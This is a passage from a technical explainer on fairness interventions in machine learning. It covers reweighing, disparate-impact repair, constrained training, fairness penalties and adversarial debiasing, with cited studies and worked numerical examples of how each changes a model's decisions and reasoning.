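Reweighing has changed the model's reasoning here and made it differ more between groups. The postcode, which previously contributed nothing to anyone's score, now raises the scores of most of these applicants from group 1 and lowers those of most from group 0. Reweighing also hurts some of the people it was meant to help. A member of group 1 who lives in the first postcode now scores 0.38, which is lower than without reweighing.

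The effect also depends on the type of model. A linear formula that cannot match the true probabilities must make errors, and the weights influence where those errors fall. The weights can therefore change the coefficients on income and tenure even if the model has group membership as an input.

### Recent tests of reweighing

In two comparisons from 2025, the standard weights brought only modest benefits. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) trained random forests on 11 datasets with equal weights, with Kamiran and Calders's weights, and with weights found by a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of weights and recombines the best. For each dataset, they trained 1,000 models per method in each of 20 repetitions and scored each set of models on the range of trade-offs it offered between predictive performance and fairness. Overall, Kamiran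 and Calders's weights did not differ significantly from equal weights. Because the score covers a whole set of models, a single reweighed model may still have a smaller gap than a single ordinary one.

With accuracy and demographic parity as the two goals, the evolved weights beat both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets. The genetic algorithm still assigned one weight to each combination of group and outcome. For an ideal model that takes group membership as an input, searching over such weights amounts to searching over cut-offs.

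Saini and colleagues warn that demographic parity can improve because some people get worse decisions. In their toy example, a model accepts neither of the two people in one group and three of the four in another. After reweighing, it still accepts nobody in the first group and now accepts only one in the second. The gap in acceptance rates falls from 75 percentage points to 25, and accuracy stays at 67%.

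Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, tested reweighing on simulated loan applications from a richer and a poorer group, in 16 scenarios with different amounts of prejudice and under-representation. When they trained on all the data at once, reweighing made most models fairer, though not substantially, and predictive performance fell in every scenario. Models trained under a demographic parity constraint were the fairest in all 16.

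### Repairing the features

A developer can also change the features. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) starts from the American legal concept of disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral selection process produces widely different outcomes for different groups. The paper adopts a rule of thumb from the federal employment regulator, under which a process is suspect if one group's selection rate is 80% or less of the other's.

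"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" proves that disparate impact is possible only if the features reveal the group to some extent. Suppose a lender approves 50% of the majority and 40% of the minority, which is exactly at the limit of the four-fifths rule. Someone who knows only the decisions could guess "majority" for everyone approved and "minority" for everyone refused. This guess is wrong for 50% of the majority and 40% of the minority, an average error of 45%. So if nobody can guess the group from the features with an average error of 45% or less, no model that uses only those features and approves 40% of the minority can break the rule.

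Feldman and colleagues' disparate impact remover makes a person's group harder to guess from the data. For each numerical feature, it finds the person's rank within their own group and replaces their value with the median of all the groups' values at that rank. With two groups, this is the midpoint. Feldman and colleagues illustrate it with invented scores on the SAT, an American college admission test. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get a repaired score of 625. Everybody keeps their rank within their group, and the recorded outcomes stay the same.

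A developer can also repair the data partially, by moving each value a fraction λ of the way:

new value = (1 − λ) × old value + λ × fully repaired value

With λ = 0.5, the woman's score becomes 687.5 and the man's 562.5.

The loss of predictive performance varies a great deal between datasets. Feldman and colleagues measured performance as one minus the average of the error rates for the two outcomes, so random guessing scores 50%. Full repair by sex lowered performance on American income data from about 74% to 72%. On German credit data, where the groups were people under and over 25, performance fell from about 72% to 50%, so the repair had removed all the information useful for prediction.

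The repair also has to be applied to new data after training. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), an evaluation of fairness methods, notes that the implementation modifies test data as well as training data. A lender would therefore need to know a new applicant's group to score them, a requirement Kamiran and Calders had wanted to avoid.

The resulting model uses a single formula for everyone's repaired scores, but it does not apply the same criteria to their original scores. A man and a woman who both got 500 enter the model with 625 and 437.5, respectively. An attribution based on repaired values would hide this difference, because the repair happens before the model computes anything.

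Some information about the group also survives in combinations of features. Feldman and colleagues prove that the repair works for a single feature, and they repair multiple features one at a time. Suppose that income and tenure are each either high or low, and that half of each group is high on each. In group 0 the two always match, while in group 1 they are always opposite. Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both groups, so the remover changes nothing, but anyone who sees both features can tell which group a person is in. A lender that requires both to be high would approve half of group 0 and nobody from group 1. A neural network could learn to use such a combination without anyone intending it.

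*Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a repair that leaves a finished model's formula unchanged, as threshold adjustment does. A randomised procedure changes the inputs of people from the disadvantaged group, and only in ways that improve their outcomes. The randomness is a practical problem because an applicant could get a different answer by applying again.

### Why the effect of weights can fade in neural networks

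Record weights have less influence on a large neural network because it can fit every training record. Once the network classifies all the records correctly, it can reduce its training loss further by making its outputs more extreme. The records closest to the decision boundary then account for most of the loss, and training pushes the boundary towards the position with the widest margin on both sides. That position depends on where the records lie, not on their weights. Tripling a record's weight has about the same effect as shifting the network's output for it by log 3, and this shift matters less as the outputs grow.

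Earlier theory had established this behaviour for linear networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether it also held for realistic ones. They trained networks on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had largely disappeared. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure is somewhat inflated because they took a majority vote over nine runs of each weighting before comparing the weightings.

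The same pattern appeared when BERT, a language model, was trained to recognise paraphrases. The effect took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas developers typically train BERT for three or four. The weights on training examples can therefore matter in practice because training stops early. Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) also restored some of the weights' effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the network's intermediate numbers. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. So the influence of the weights depends on training settings that have no obvious connection to fairness.

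Removing records had a lasting effect, unlike weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton left out some of the cats or dogs, the network favoured the larger class, and weighting the remaining records did not correct this. So reweighing and dropping records can produce different results in a network trained for a long time, even though they are interchangeable for an ideal model.

These experiments weighted classes of images and sentences, not protected groups. Xu, Ye and Ruan later gave a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments on artificial data and the same image collection, and again found that the effect was significant early in training and then faded.

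*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to weights that change during training. ERM (empirical risk minimisation) is ordinary training without special weights. Group DRO, one of the methods the paper covers, repeatedly raises the weight of whichever groups the model currently predicts worst.

Their argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than training records. With squared error, each training step changes the parameters θ as follows:

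θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η Σᵢ qᵢ(t) xᵢ ( f(xᵢ) − yᵢ )

Here η is the step size, qᵢ(t) is the weight of record i at step t, and xᵢ is that record's list of features. Whatever the weights, every step is a sum of multiples of the training records, so the total change in the parameters is too. If the records are linearly independent, only one such sum fits all the outcomes exactly. Every weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore produces the same model as unweighted training, with the same decisions and attributions.

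Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide neural networks trained with squared error. The difference from ordinary training shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider. Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to make the model fit the training data noticeably worse.

The theorems assume a linear or extremely wide model and training without early stopping. A linear credit model with ten features and ten thousand records can't fit every outcome, so the weights on its training examples still have an effect. The theorems apply more directly to large networks that can memorise their training data.

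### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the wrong features may still have learned the right ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), using images of waterbirds and landbirds in which 95% of the training birds appeared against the matching background. An ordinary network's worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, was only 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network's worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%. It had learned to recognise the birds, but gave the background too much weight in its final calculation.

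Their method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the hidden representation and replaces only the last layer, which turns that representation into a score. They train the new layer on a small dataset with the same number of examples for every combination of group and outcome. This makes group and outcome unrelated in the dataset, which is also the aim of reweighing. The results were better when the network had not already trained on these examples.

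One test close to a fairness problem was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up only 1% of the training data. A new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% with ordinary training to 88.3%, but lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 91.3%. Group DRO, which trains the whole network, reached 88.9% on the worst group. This result is consistent with the theorems of Zhai and colleagues, who note that such methods can work with strong regularisation or, on some easy tasks, early stopping.

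Kirichenko and colleagues also summarise a follow-up study, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), which found that the features learned in ordinary training were highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as Group DRO. This suggests that much of the benefit of group-balanced training comes from how the last layer combines the features. The evidence is indirect, because two networks can have different features that are equally useful.

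A new last layer can change the reasoning substantially even though the hidden representation stays the same. The score depends more on the bird and less on the background, so pixel attributions should shift the same way. But the effect is limited. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a network on images whose shape suggested one object and whose texture suggested another, and its predictions matched the shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining the last layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

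Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They concluded that it can improve accuracy for the worst-performing group but that the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. A hospital that checked only each group's accuracy could therefore see an improvement while the model still relied partly on the wrong features.

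## Training under a fairness constraint

In training under a fairness constraint, the algorithm looks for the most accurate model among those whose gap between groups stays below a chosen limit, such as 0.05. Reweighing, by contrast, fixes each record's weight before training starts, so nobody knows how large the gap will be until the model is finished.

### Putting a price on unfair decisions

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, solve this problem by repeatedly training an ordinary classifier with different penalties for its mistakes. Their method, usually called the reductions method, handles demographic parity, equalized odds and many other criteria that compare average decisions across fixed sets of people. It can't handle calibration, because the set of people who receive a given score changes with the model.

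The method combines error and unfairness in one quantity, the Lagrangian:

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σₖ λₖ × ( violationₖ(Q) − εₖ )

Q is the classifier, each k is one fairness requirement, εₖ is the violation the developer will tolerate, and λₖ is the penalty weight for exceeding it. Agarwal and colleagues treat the search as a game between two players, each a step in the algorithm. One player sets the weights to make L as large as possible, so it raises the weight on any requirement that the current classifier breaks. The other uses those weights to assign a loss to each training record and trains a new classifier to minimise the total loss. The rounds continue until neither player could gain more than a small amount by departing from its average play so far.

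Under demographic parity, the prices add an amount δ to the cost of approving someone, and this amount depends only on the person's group. With two groups, the average of δ over the training data is zero. Take the lender with 60 past borrowers from group 0 and 40 from group 1, and suppose that the current prices give δ = 0.2 for group 0 and δ = −0.3 for group 1:

| Group | Outcome | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Weight in training |
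|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repaid | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | Defaulted | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | Repaid | −0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | Defaulted | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs. Each round is therefore a kind of reweighing, except that the weights depend on earlier classifiers' decisions. Large penalties can also reverse a label. If δ for group 1 fell to −1.2, approving a defaulter from that group would have a lower cost than refusing them, so training would treat the record as a repayer's.

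The result is a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. The system draws one at random for each decision, so two identical applicants can get different decisions, or the same decision for different reasons. SHAP contributions add up across sums of models, so the explanation of the mixture's average prediction is the average of the classifiers' separate explanations, which may not match the explanation for the classifier that decided a particular case. A lender that wants a single model can instead try a grid of penalty weights and pick one of the resulting classifiers, though it may be less accurate or less fair than the mixture.

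On four datasets, the reductions method generally matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and threshold adjustment. However, Agarwal and colleagues ran threshold adjustment only with a target gap of zero, a disadvantage that Cruz and Hardt later removed.

### Penalties inside the training loss

Retraining a large neural network dozens of times is expensive, so developers often add a penalty to its training loss instead:

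total loss = prediction loss + λ × unfairness

For the penalty, developers use a smooth substitute for the gap in approval rates, such as the correlation between group and score. The gap itself changes only when somebody's score crosses the cut-off, which leaves gradient-based training with no slope to follow.

If λ is fixed in advance, the developer finds out only afterwards how large a gap it produces. Lagrangian training adjusts λ along the way:

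λ ← max( 0, λ + η × (gap − ε) )

where η is a step size. The price rises while the gap exceeds the limit ε and falls once the gap is below it. This is the same game as in the reductions method, but the network takes a small training step in each round, and the developer ends up with one network and no mixture.

The smooth substitute does not always reduce disparity between groups. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, tested a constraint of this kind, designed by Zafar and colleagues, on credit card default data. Accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, and the ratio between the two groups' rates of positive predictions worsened slightly, from 88% to 85%.

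The constraints in these methods refer only to decisions, groups and recorded outcomes, so none of the methods targets the model's reasoning. The general notation of Agarwal and colleagues would let a developer include features in a constraint, for instance by requiring equal approval rates among applicants with similar incomes. That would still restrict only the decisions for those applicants, not how the score weighs income against tenure. The lender that swaps its weights between groups already meets demographic parity and equalized odds, so neither constraint would require training to change its formulas.

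### If the model sees the group label

With the group label as an input and the true probability of repayment p for each applicant, the effect of the prices is easy to work out. Approving an applicant costs 1 − p + δ on average and refusing them costs p, so approval is the cheaper choice if

p ≥ (1 + δ) / 2

With the values in the table, this gives a cut-off of 0.60 for group 0 and 0.35 for group 1. The constraint has changed the cut-offs but not the ranking of applicants within each group.

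This holds more generally. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that the best decision rule under demographic parity is a separate cut-off on the true probability for each group, because whatever share of a group the lender has to approve, it does best by approving those most likely to repay. They proved the same for equal false-positive rates with a longer argument. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, reached a similar result by treating fairness measures as costs of misclassification. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues showed that group-dependent cut-offs are also optimal under equal opportunity, and gave a formula for them.

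Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extend the theorem to partial fairness and a wide range of criteria, and stress that it holds for pre-, in- and post-processing alike. They also found that if the criterion measures how much decisions help or harm people, the best rule may depart from its usual form and have an upper cut-off, which favours people who are less likely to succeed.

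Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the theorem to estimate how fairness constraints on bail decisions would affect detention and violent crime, with data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They fixed the share of defendants detained at 30%. Under demographic parity, 17% of those detained would have been released under a single cut-off, and violent crime by released defendants would rise by an estimated 9%.

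The theorem implies that an ideal constrained model that knows each person's group makes the same decisions as an accurate model with adjusted cut-offs. The constrained model therefore doesn't have to weight income or tenure differently. But the theorem covers only the decisions, which many different scores can produce, and it assumes that the true probabilities are known. A fairness constraint can change the coefficients on income and tenure in a model too simple to match those probabilities, just as reweighing can.

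### A penalty as a correction to a finished model

A developer can get the effect of a fairness penalty without retraining the original model. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, start from a fact about linear regression. If the old model is the linear model with the smallest squared error, then any other linear model satisfies

error(new) = error(old) + average of (new score − old score)²

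Ţifrea and colleagues proved that, for generalised linear models such as logistic regression, minimising the new model's error plus a fairness penalty is the same as keeping its scores close to the old model's while reducing the penalty. This holds because the old model's error is a constant, provided that closeness is measured with a distance suited to each type of model.

The proof does not extend to neural networks, but it suggested a method for them:

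new score = old score + T(x)

Here the scores are logits, and T is a small correction model trained to reduce the penalty while keeping the scores close to the old ones. In experiments with three fairness criteria, this gave much the same trade-offs between fairness and error as training the whole model with the penalty. T could be linear even when the old model was a three-layer neural network. For one of the penalties, producing the full range of trade-offs on American census data took 11.7 minutes instead of 85.4.

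FRAPPÉ counts as post-processing, but it changes the model's reasoning. T depends on all the features, and on the census data it was strongly correlated with marital status and family relationship, even among people of the same sex. The change is easy to inspect, though, because SHAP contributions add up when models are summed. The features' contributions to T are therefore exactly the difference between the old and new explanations, measured in logits.

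A linear correction T can't make the reasoning more alike across groups. If we treat the earlier lender's swapped formulas as logits, income has a weight of 0.5 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1. A linear correction might subtract 0.1 from the weight on income for everyone, leaving weights of 0.4 and 0.2. Two people with the same income but in different groups would then receive attributions as far apart as before. The correction could also include the group label, but that would only shift one group's scores up or down. So a developer can match the results of a fairness penalty without changing the difference in reasoning between the groups.

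### If the model does not see the group label

Many developers use the protected attribute in training but keep it out of the model's inputs, often for legal reasons. The reductions method allows this. The model then has to apply the prices according to how likely a person is to belong to each group, and the best rule becomes

approve if p(x) ≥ ½ × ( 1 + δ₀ × P(A = 0 | x) + δ₁ × P(A = 1 | x) )

With the same prices as before, the cut-off is about 0.38 for an applicant whose features suggest a 90% chance of belonging to group 1, and about 0.58 for one whose features suggest a 10% chance. As with reweighing, using proxies such as postcode improves the model's results in training, so two applicants who are equally likely to repay can get different decisions.

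Lipton and colleagues showed this with invented hiring data on 2,000 people. Past employers had hired purely on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tended to have longer hair. An ordinary model used only experience and hired far more men. When they retrained it under Zafar and colleagues' constraint, without sex as an input, the hiring rates for men and women became almost equal because the model now scored long-haired applicants higher. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men whom the ordinary model had rejected.

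Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that few employers would knowingly give a model data on hair length. Their second test used real features, from about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. The features contained only weak hints of an applicant's sex, such as country and field of interest. Even so, of the 43 applicants rejected only because of the constraint, 5 were women whose profiles were more typical of male applicants.

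The constraint raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71.4% to 77.6%, but could not raise it further. Separate cut-offs for men and women reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and almost 100% with accuracy less than one percentage point lower. This fits a theorem in the same paper that, for any given pair of approval rates, a model without the group label can be no more accurate than one with separate cut-offs.

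If the features reveal the group completely, the difference disappears, because a sufficiently flexible model can infer each person's group and apply separate cut-offs without receiving the group label. Wilms and Heitz give an example of an in-processing method that did this.

In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) measured the shift in reasoning. They trained logistic regressions with the reductions method, without the protected attribute as an input, and used SHAP to track how much each feature influenced the predictions.

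In one simulation, the outcome depended equally on two features and on the protected attribute, and only the first feature was correlated with that attribute. Leaving the attribute out of the model made the first feature more influential, because it served as a proxy. Adding a demographic parity constraint reduced the first feature's influence below its level in a model that included the attribute, and accuracy fell.

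In a second simulation by Grabowicz and colleagues, the outcome depended only on feature X₂, which had a correlation of 0.5 with the protected attribute. As they strengthened the correlation between feature X₁ and the protected attribute, the constrained models relied more and more on X₁, even though it was irrelevant to the outcome.

The reason is that X₁ can cancel out the information about the group in X₂. Suppose that all the variables are on the same scale and that X₁ has a correlation of 0.8 with the protected attribute. The score

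X₂ − 0.625 × X₁

is then uncorrelated with the attribute, because 0.5 − 0.625 × 0.8 = 0. The model can keep using X₂, which predicts the outcome, as long as it subtracts some of X₁. Anyone who read the explanation would conclude that X₁ counted against people, although it has nothing to do with the outcome.

Whether such a shift is a fault depends on what the features represent. Grabowicz and colleagues argue that an intervention should remove the protected attribute's influence and preserve the influence of everything else. They therefore prefer to train a model with the attribute and then average its predictions over the attribute's possible values, much as CAFP does. A critic could reply that a feature shaped by past discrimination should lose influence. Grabowicz and colleagues propose correcting such a feature first, which requires knowing how the discrimination affected it. The influence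 that the irrelevant feature gained in the second simulation is harder to defend.

### Feature rankings before and after

*The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Anderson and Visweswaran, 2025) reports the broadest measurements of how constrained training changes explanations. Anderson and Visweswaran applied the reductions method to four types of model on three datasets, with an equalized odds constraint between Black people and everyone else. The models predicted urinary infections in young children with fever, reoffending in the COMPAS data, and major bleeding in heart patients on blood thinners.

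For each model, they ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value before and after adding the constraint. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated:

| Model | Urinary infection (7 features) | Reoffending (9 features) | Bleeding (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
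| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The rankings changed least for logistic regression and most for neural networks. They also changed less on the bleeding data, where the equalized-odds gap was already below 0.08, so the constraint had little to correct. On the COMPAS data, the gap started between 0.31 and 0.40 and fell below 0.07.

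The study is good evidence that constrained training can change a model's reasoning, but its most striking result, a correlation of 0.61 for the neural network for urinary infections, is its least reliable. The network's recall, the share of infected children it identified, fell from 0.53 to 0.01. A model that hardly ever predicts an infection has similar error rates for every group, so it satisfies the constraint without being useful to a hospital. The tree-based models on the COMPAS data are more informative because they lost only one or two percentage points of accuracy, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88.

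The study's significance tests are also misleading. Anderson and Visweswaran tested the hypothesis that the rankings before and after are uncorrelated, and when they could not reject it, they concluded that the rankings differ significantly. But failing to reject it only means that there are too few data to rule out a correlation of zero. With 7 features, even a strong correlation can fail the test, while a much weaker one passes easily with 210. Anderson and Visweswaran therefore mark the random forest for urinary infections as significantly changed, although its rankings have a correlation of 0.93, and describe the neural network's rankings for non-Black heart patients as stable, with a correlation of 0.76.

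With only seven features, the correlation is also a coarse measure. If two neighbouring features swap places in the ranking, it falls to 0.96, the value for logistic regression. If one feature drops from first place to fourth and the others keep their order, it falls to 0.79. Race is one of the seven features in the infection data, and the threshold theorem shows that an ideal model with race as an input could satisfy the constraint just by changing how much race counts. A correlation of 0.79 could therefore result from a shift in the cut-offs, with fever and medical history counting exactly as before.

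Some of the change may not come from the fairness constraint. Anderson and Visweswaran compared one ordinary model with one constrained model in each case, but retraining a neural network from a different random starting point can also reorder its features. Without a comparison of ordinary models trained from different starting points, it is unclear how much of the drop to 0.67 on the COMPAS data comes from the constraint.

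They also calculated the correlations separately by race. For the neural network on the infection data, the correlation was 0.57 for Black children and 0.75 for the others, so the order of the features changed more for Black children. Each correlation compares a group's ranking only with its own earlier ranking, so the two groups' rankings could have become more or less alike.

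## Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing trains two models. The adversary learns to guess each person's group, and the predictor learns to predict the outcome while keeping the adversary's guesses poor. The adversary replaces the fixed formula for unfairness that a fairness penalty needs, such as the correlation between group and score, because groups can still differ in ways the formula misses.

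### How the two models train together

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, place the adversary at the predictor's output. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the score, while for equalized odds it also receives the true outcome. If one group repays more often, the outcome alone then helps the adversary predict group membership, so the predictor only has to ensure that the score adds no further information about the group. For equal opportunity, the adversary trains only on people with the outcome in question, such as those who repaid. It always receives the score rather than the yes-or-no decision, because the decision provides no usable gradient for training.

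At every step, the adversary adjusts its own parameters to guess better. The predictor then adjusts its parameters θ. Write gₚ for the gradient of the prediction loss and gₐ for the gradient of the adversary's loss, both taken with respect to θ. The update is

θ ← θ − η × [ gₚ − proj(gₚ) − α × gₐ ]

where η is the step size and proj(gₚ) is the part of gₚ that lies along gₐ:

proj(gₚ) = ( gₚ · gₐ / gₐ · gₐ ) × gₐ

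The first term improves the predictions. The projection term removes any part of that improvement that would also change the adversary's loss. The last term increases the adversary's loss, with a strength set by α.

Suppose the predictor has two parameters, with gₚ = (3, 2) and gₐ = (1, 0). Ordinary training would move them in the direction (−3, −2), which lowers the adversary's loss as well as the predictor's. Adding only the last term, with α = 1, changes the direction to (−2, −2), which still lowers the adversary's loss. The projection term removes (3, 0) from gₚ, so the full update direction is (1, −2). For a small step size η, the prediction loss falls by about η and the adversary's loss rises by about η. With α = 2, the direction would be (2, −2) and the prediction loss would rise, so α controls how much accuracy the developer gives up.

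Zhang and colleagues proved that if both models converge and their losses are convex, the adversary gains nothing from the score. If the adversary can also make the best possible guess, the chosen fairness criterion holds. They acknowledge that most neural networks don't have convex losses.

### Results on census incomes

Zhang and colleagues tested the equalized-odds version on the Adult dataset, using a logistic regression to predict from census data who had a high income. Sex was the protected attribute.

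| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners correctly identified | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| Low earners wrongly predicted to earn more | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The equalized-odds gap fell from about 0.08 to 0.01, and accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. Neither remaining difference between the sexes was statistically significant. However, the model correctly identified only 2 more high-earning women, and it identified 222 fewer high-earning men. It also wrongly predicted a high income for 193 more women.

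In an artificial example from the same paper, the model's inputs are the group r (0 or 1) and a measurement u that helps predict the outcome and averages one unit higher in group 1. Ordinary training gave a score of σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ converts the sum to a probability. Training against an adversary for demographic parity gave σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). The weight on u barely changed, but the weight on r became negative, which cancels group 1's higher average on u.

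With a cut-off of 0.50, the ordinary model approves people in group 0 with u above 0 and people in group 1 with u above −1. The debiased model swaps these two limits, and it still had to use the group label to make its score independent of the group. A lender could have set the same limits by choosing new cut-offs for u, as the threshold theorem suggests for a model that sees the group label.

### Moving the adversary to a hidden layer

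An adversary that sees only a model's output constrains only that output. Like a fairness constraint, it would not change the lender with swapped weights, because that lender's scores contain no information about the group.

A network can also produce fair outputs without removing the group from its hidden representation. In *FairSplit*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of model on the Adult data and tested how well a linear classifier could predict a person's sex from the hidden representation. Its accuracy, averaged over the two sexes, was 71.7% for an ordinary network and 80.0% for one trained with adversarial debiasing. A nonlinear classifier did about equally well on both, at 79.1% and 80.1%. If anything, adversarial debiasing made sex easier to predict. The artificial example suggests a possible reason. A network may need to represent the group internally to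 cancel the group's effect on the score.

A developer who wants to remove the group from the network's internals can connect the adversary to a hidden layer. The usual technique is the gradient reversal layer, from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), which introduced it to help a network trained on one kind of data work on another. The layer passes the hidden representation to the adversary unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ, so the earlier layers learn to do the opposite of what would help the adversary. In effect, they minimise

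prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the goal as features that are useful for the task but do not vary with the source of the data. Fairness researchers replaced the data source with the protected attribute. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) used an adversary on the intermediate representation and found that other developers could reuse that representation for new tasks and get some improvement in fairness on those tasks too.

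If nobody could infer the group from the hidden representation, every decision based on it would satisfy demographic parity. But Shkabrii and colleagues cite a theorem that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, a lender that approves equal shares of both will have error rates that add up to at least 20 percentage points, whether the mistakes fall on one group or both.

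Even complete removal would not make the network apply the same criteria to both groups. Suppose the early layers of a network output the pair (income, tenure) for group 0 and (tenure, income) for group 1, and the last layer computes

score = 0.10 + 0.5 × first number + 0.3 × second number

This is the same case as the lender with swapped weights. Because income and tenure are interchangeable in that lender's population, the pairs have the same distribution in both groups, and no adversary can predict a person's group from a pair, even though income still counts for more in one group and tenure in the other.

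A lender's model can also apply one formula to everyone and still reveal group membership in its hidden layer. If that layer encodes income and one group earns more on average, it carries information about the group, even though the model treats income identically for both groups. Training against a hidden-layer adversary therefore changes the network's internals, and may change which features drive the score, but the adversary tests only whether group membership can be predicted from that layer, not whether features count the same way for different groups.

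### A fresh classifier recovers the group

Adversarial training can also fail to remove information about group membership. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to predict either a Twitter message's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They used a gradient reversal layer to try to hide the writer's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimates based on location and dialect. The data contained equal numbers of messages for every combination of task label and group, so group membership did not help predict the task label.

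On the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy at guessing race fell to 49.0%, about chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its hidden representation. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data, but it guessed race correctly 56.0% of the time. On messages not used in the original training, it reached 59.7%.

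| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

So the adversary reduced the leakage, but its failure to detect the remaining information was poor evidence that the information was gone. This is probably because the network keeps changing while the adversary trains, and can shift the information into a form the adversary has not yet learned to detect. An attacker trained on a frozen network has time to learn to detect it.

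In newer models, too, a protected attribute can remain detectable after adversarial training. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) examines whether the vectors a language model produces while summarising reveal a patient's gender as recorded in health records. Training with a two-layer adversary lowered a simple classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 0.769 to 0.700, where chance is 0.50. The quality of the summaries hardly changed.

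### Why a probe is a poor guide

Both the adversary and the attacker are probes, classifiers trained to predict an attribute from a representation. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a removal method that relies on a probe can fail even in ideal conditions. They consider a representation with separate features for the task and the unwanted attribute, where the attribute's features alone identify it perfectly. If the task and the attribute are correlated, the probe may still use some task features, because training tends to produce a boundary with a wide margin and those features can widen it.

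This matters for null-space projection, a method that trains a linear probe for the attribute, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats. Suppose a representation consists of one number for profession and one for gender, and that the probe for gender has weights of 0.6 on profession and 0.8 on gender. Deleting that direction gives

new profession value = 0.64 × profession − 0.48 × gender

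If two people both have a profession value of 0.5, but one has a gender value of 1 and the other −1, their new profession values are −0.16 and 0.80. A classifier that uses only whether the profession value is positive treated them alike before the attempt to remove gender and treats them differently after it, so the attempt has made a fair classifier unfair.

Kumar and colleagues found the same effect in experiments. In one, the task was to detect number words in sentences, and the unwanted attribute was sentence length. They started with a classifier that did not use length. After they applied null-space projection with length and label matching in 80% of the sentences, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Further rounds of deletion reduced its accuracy on the task to that of random guessing.

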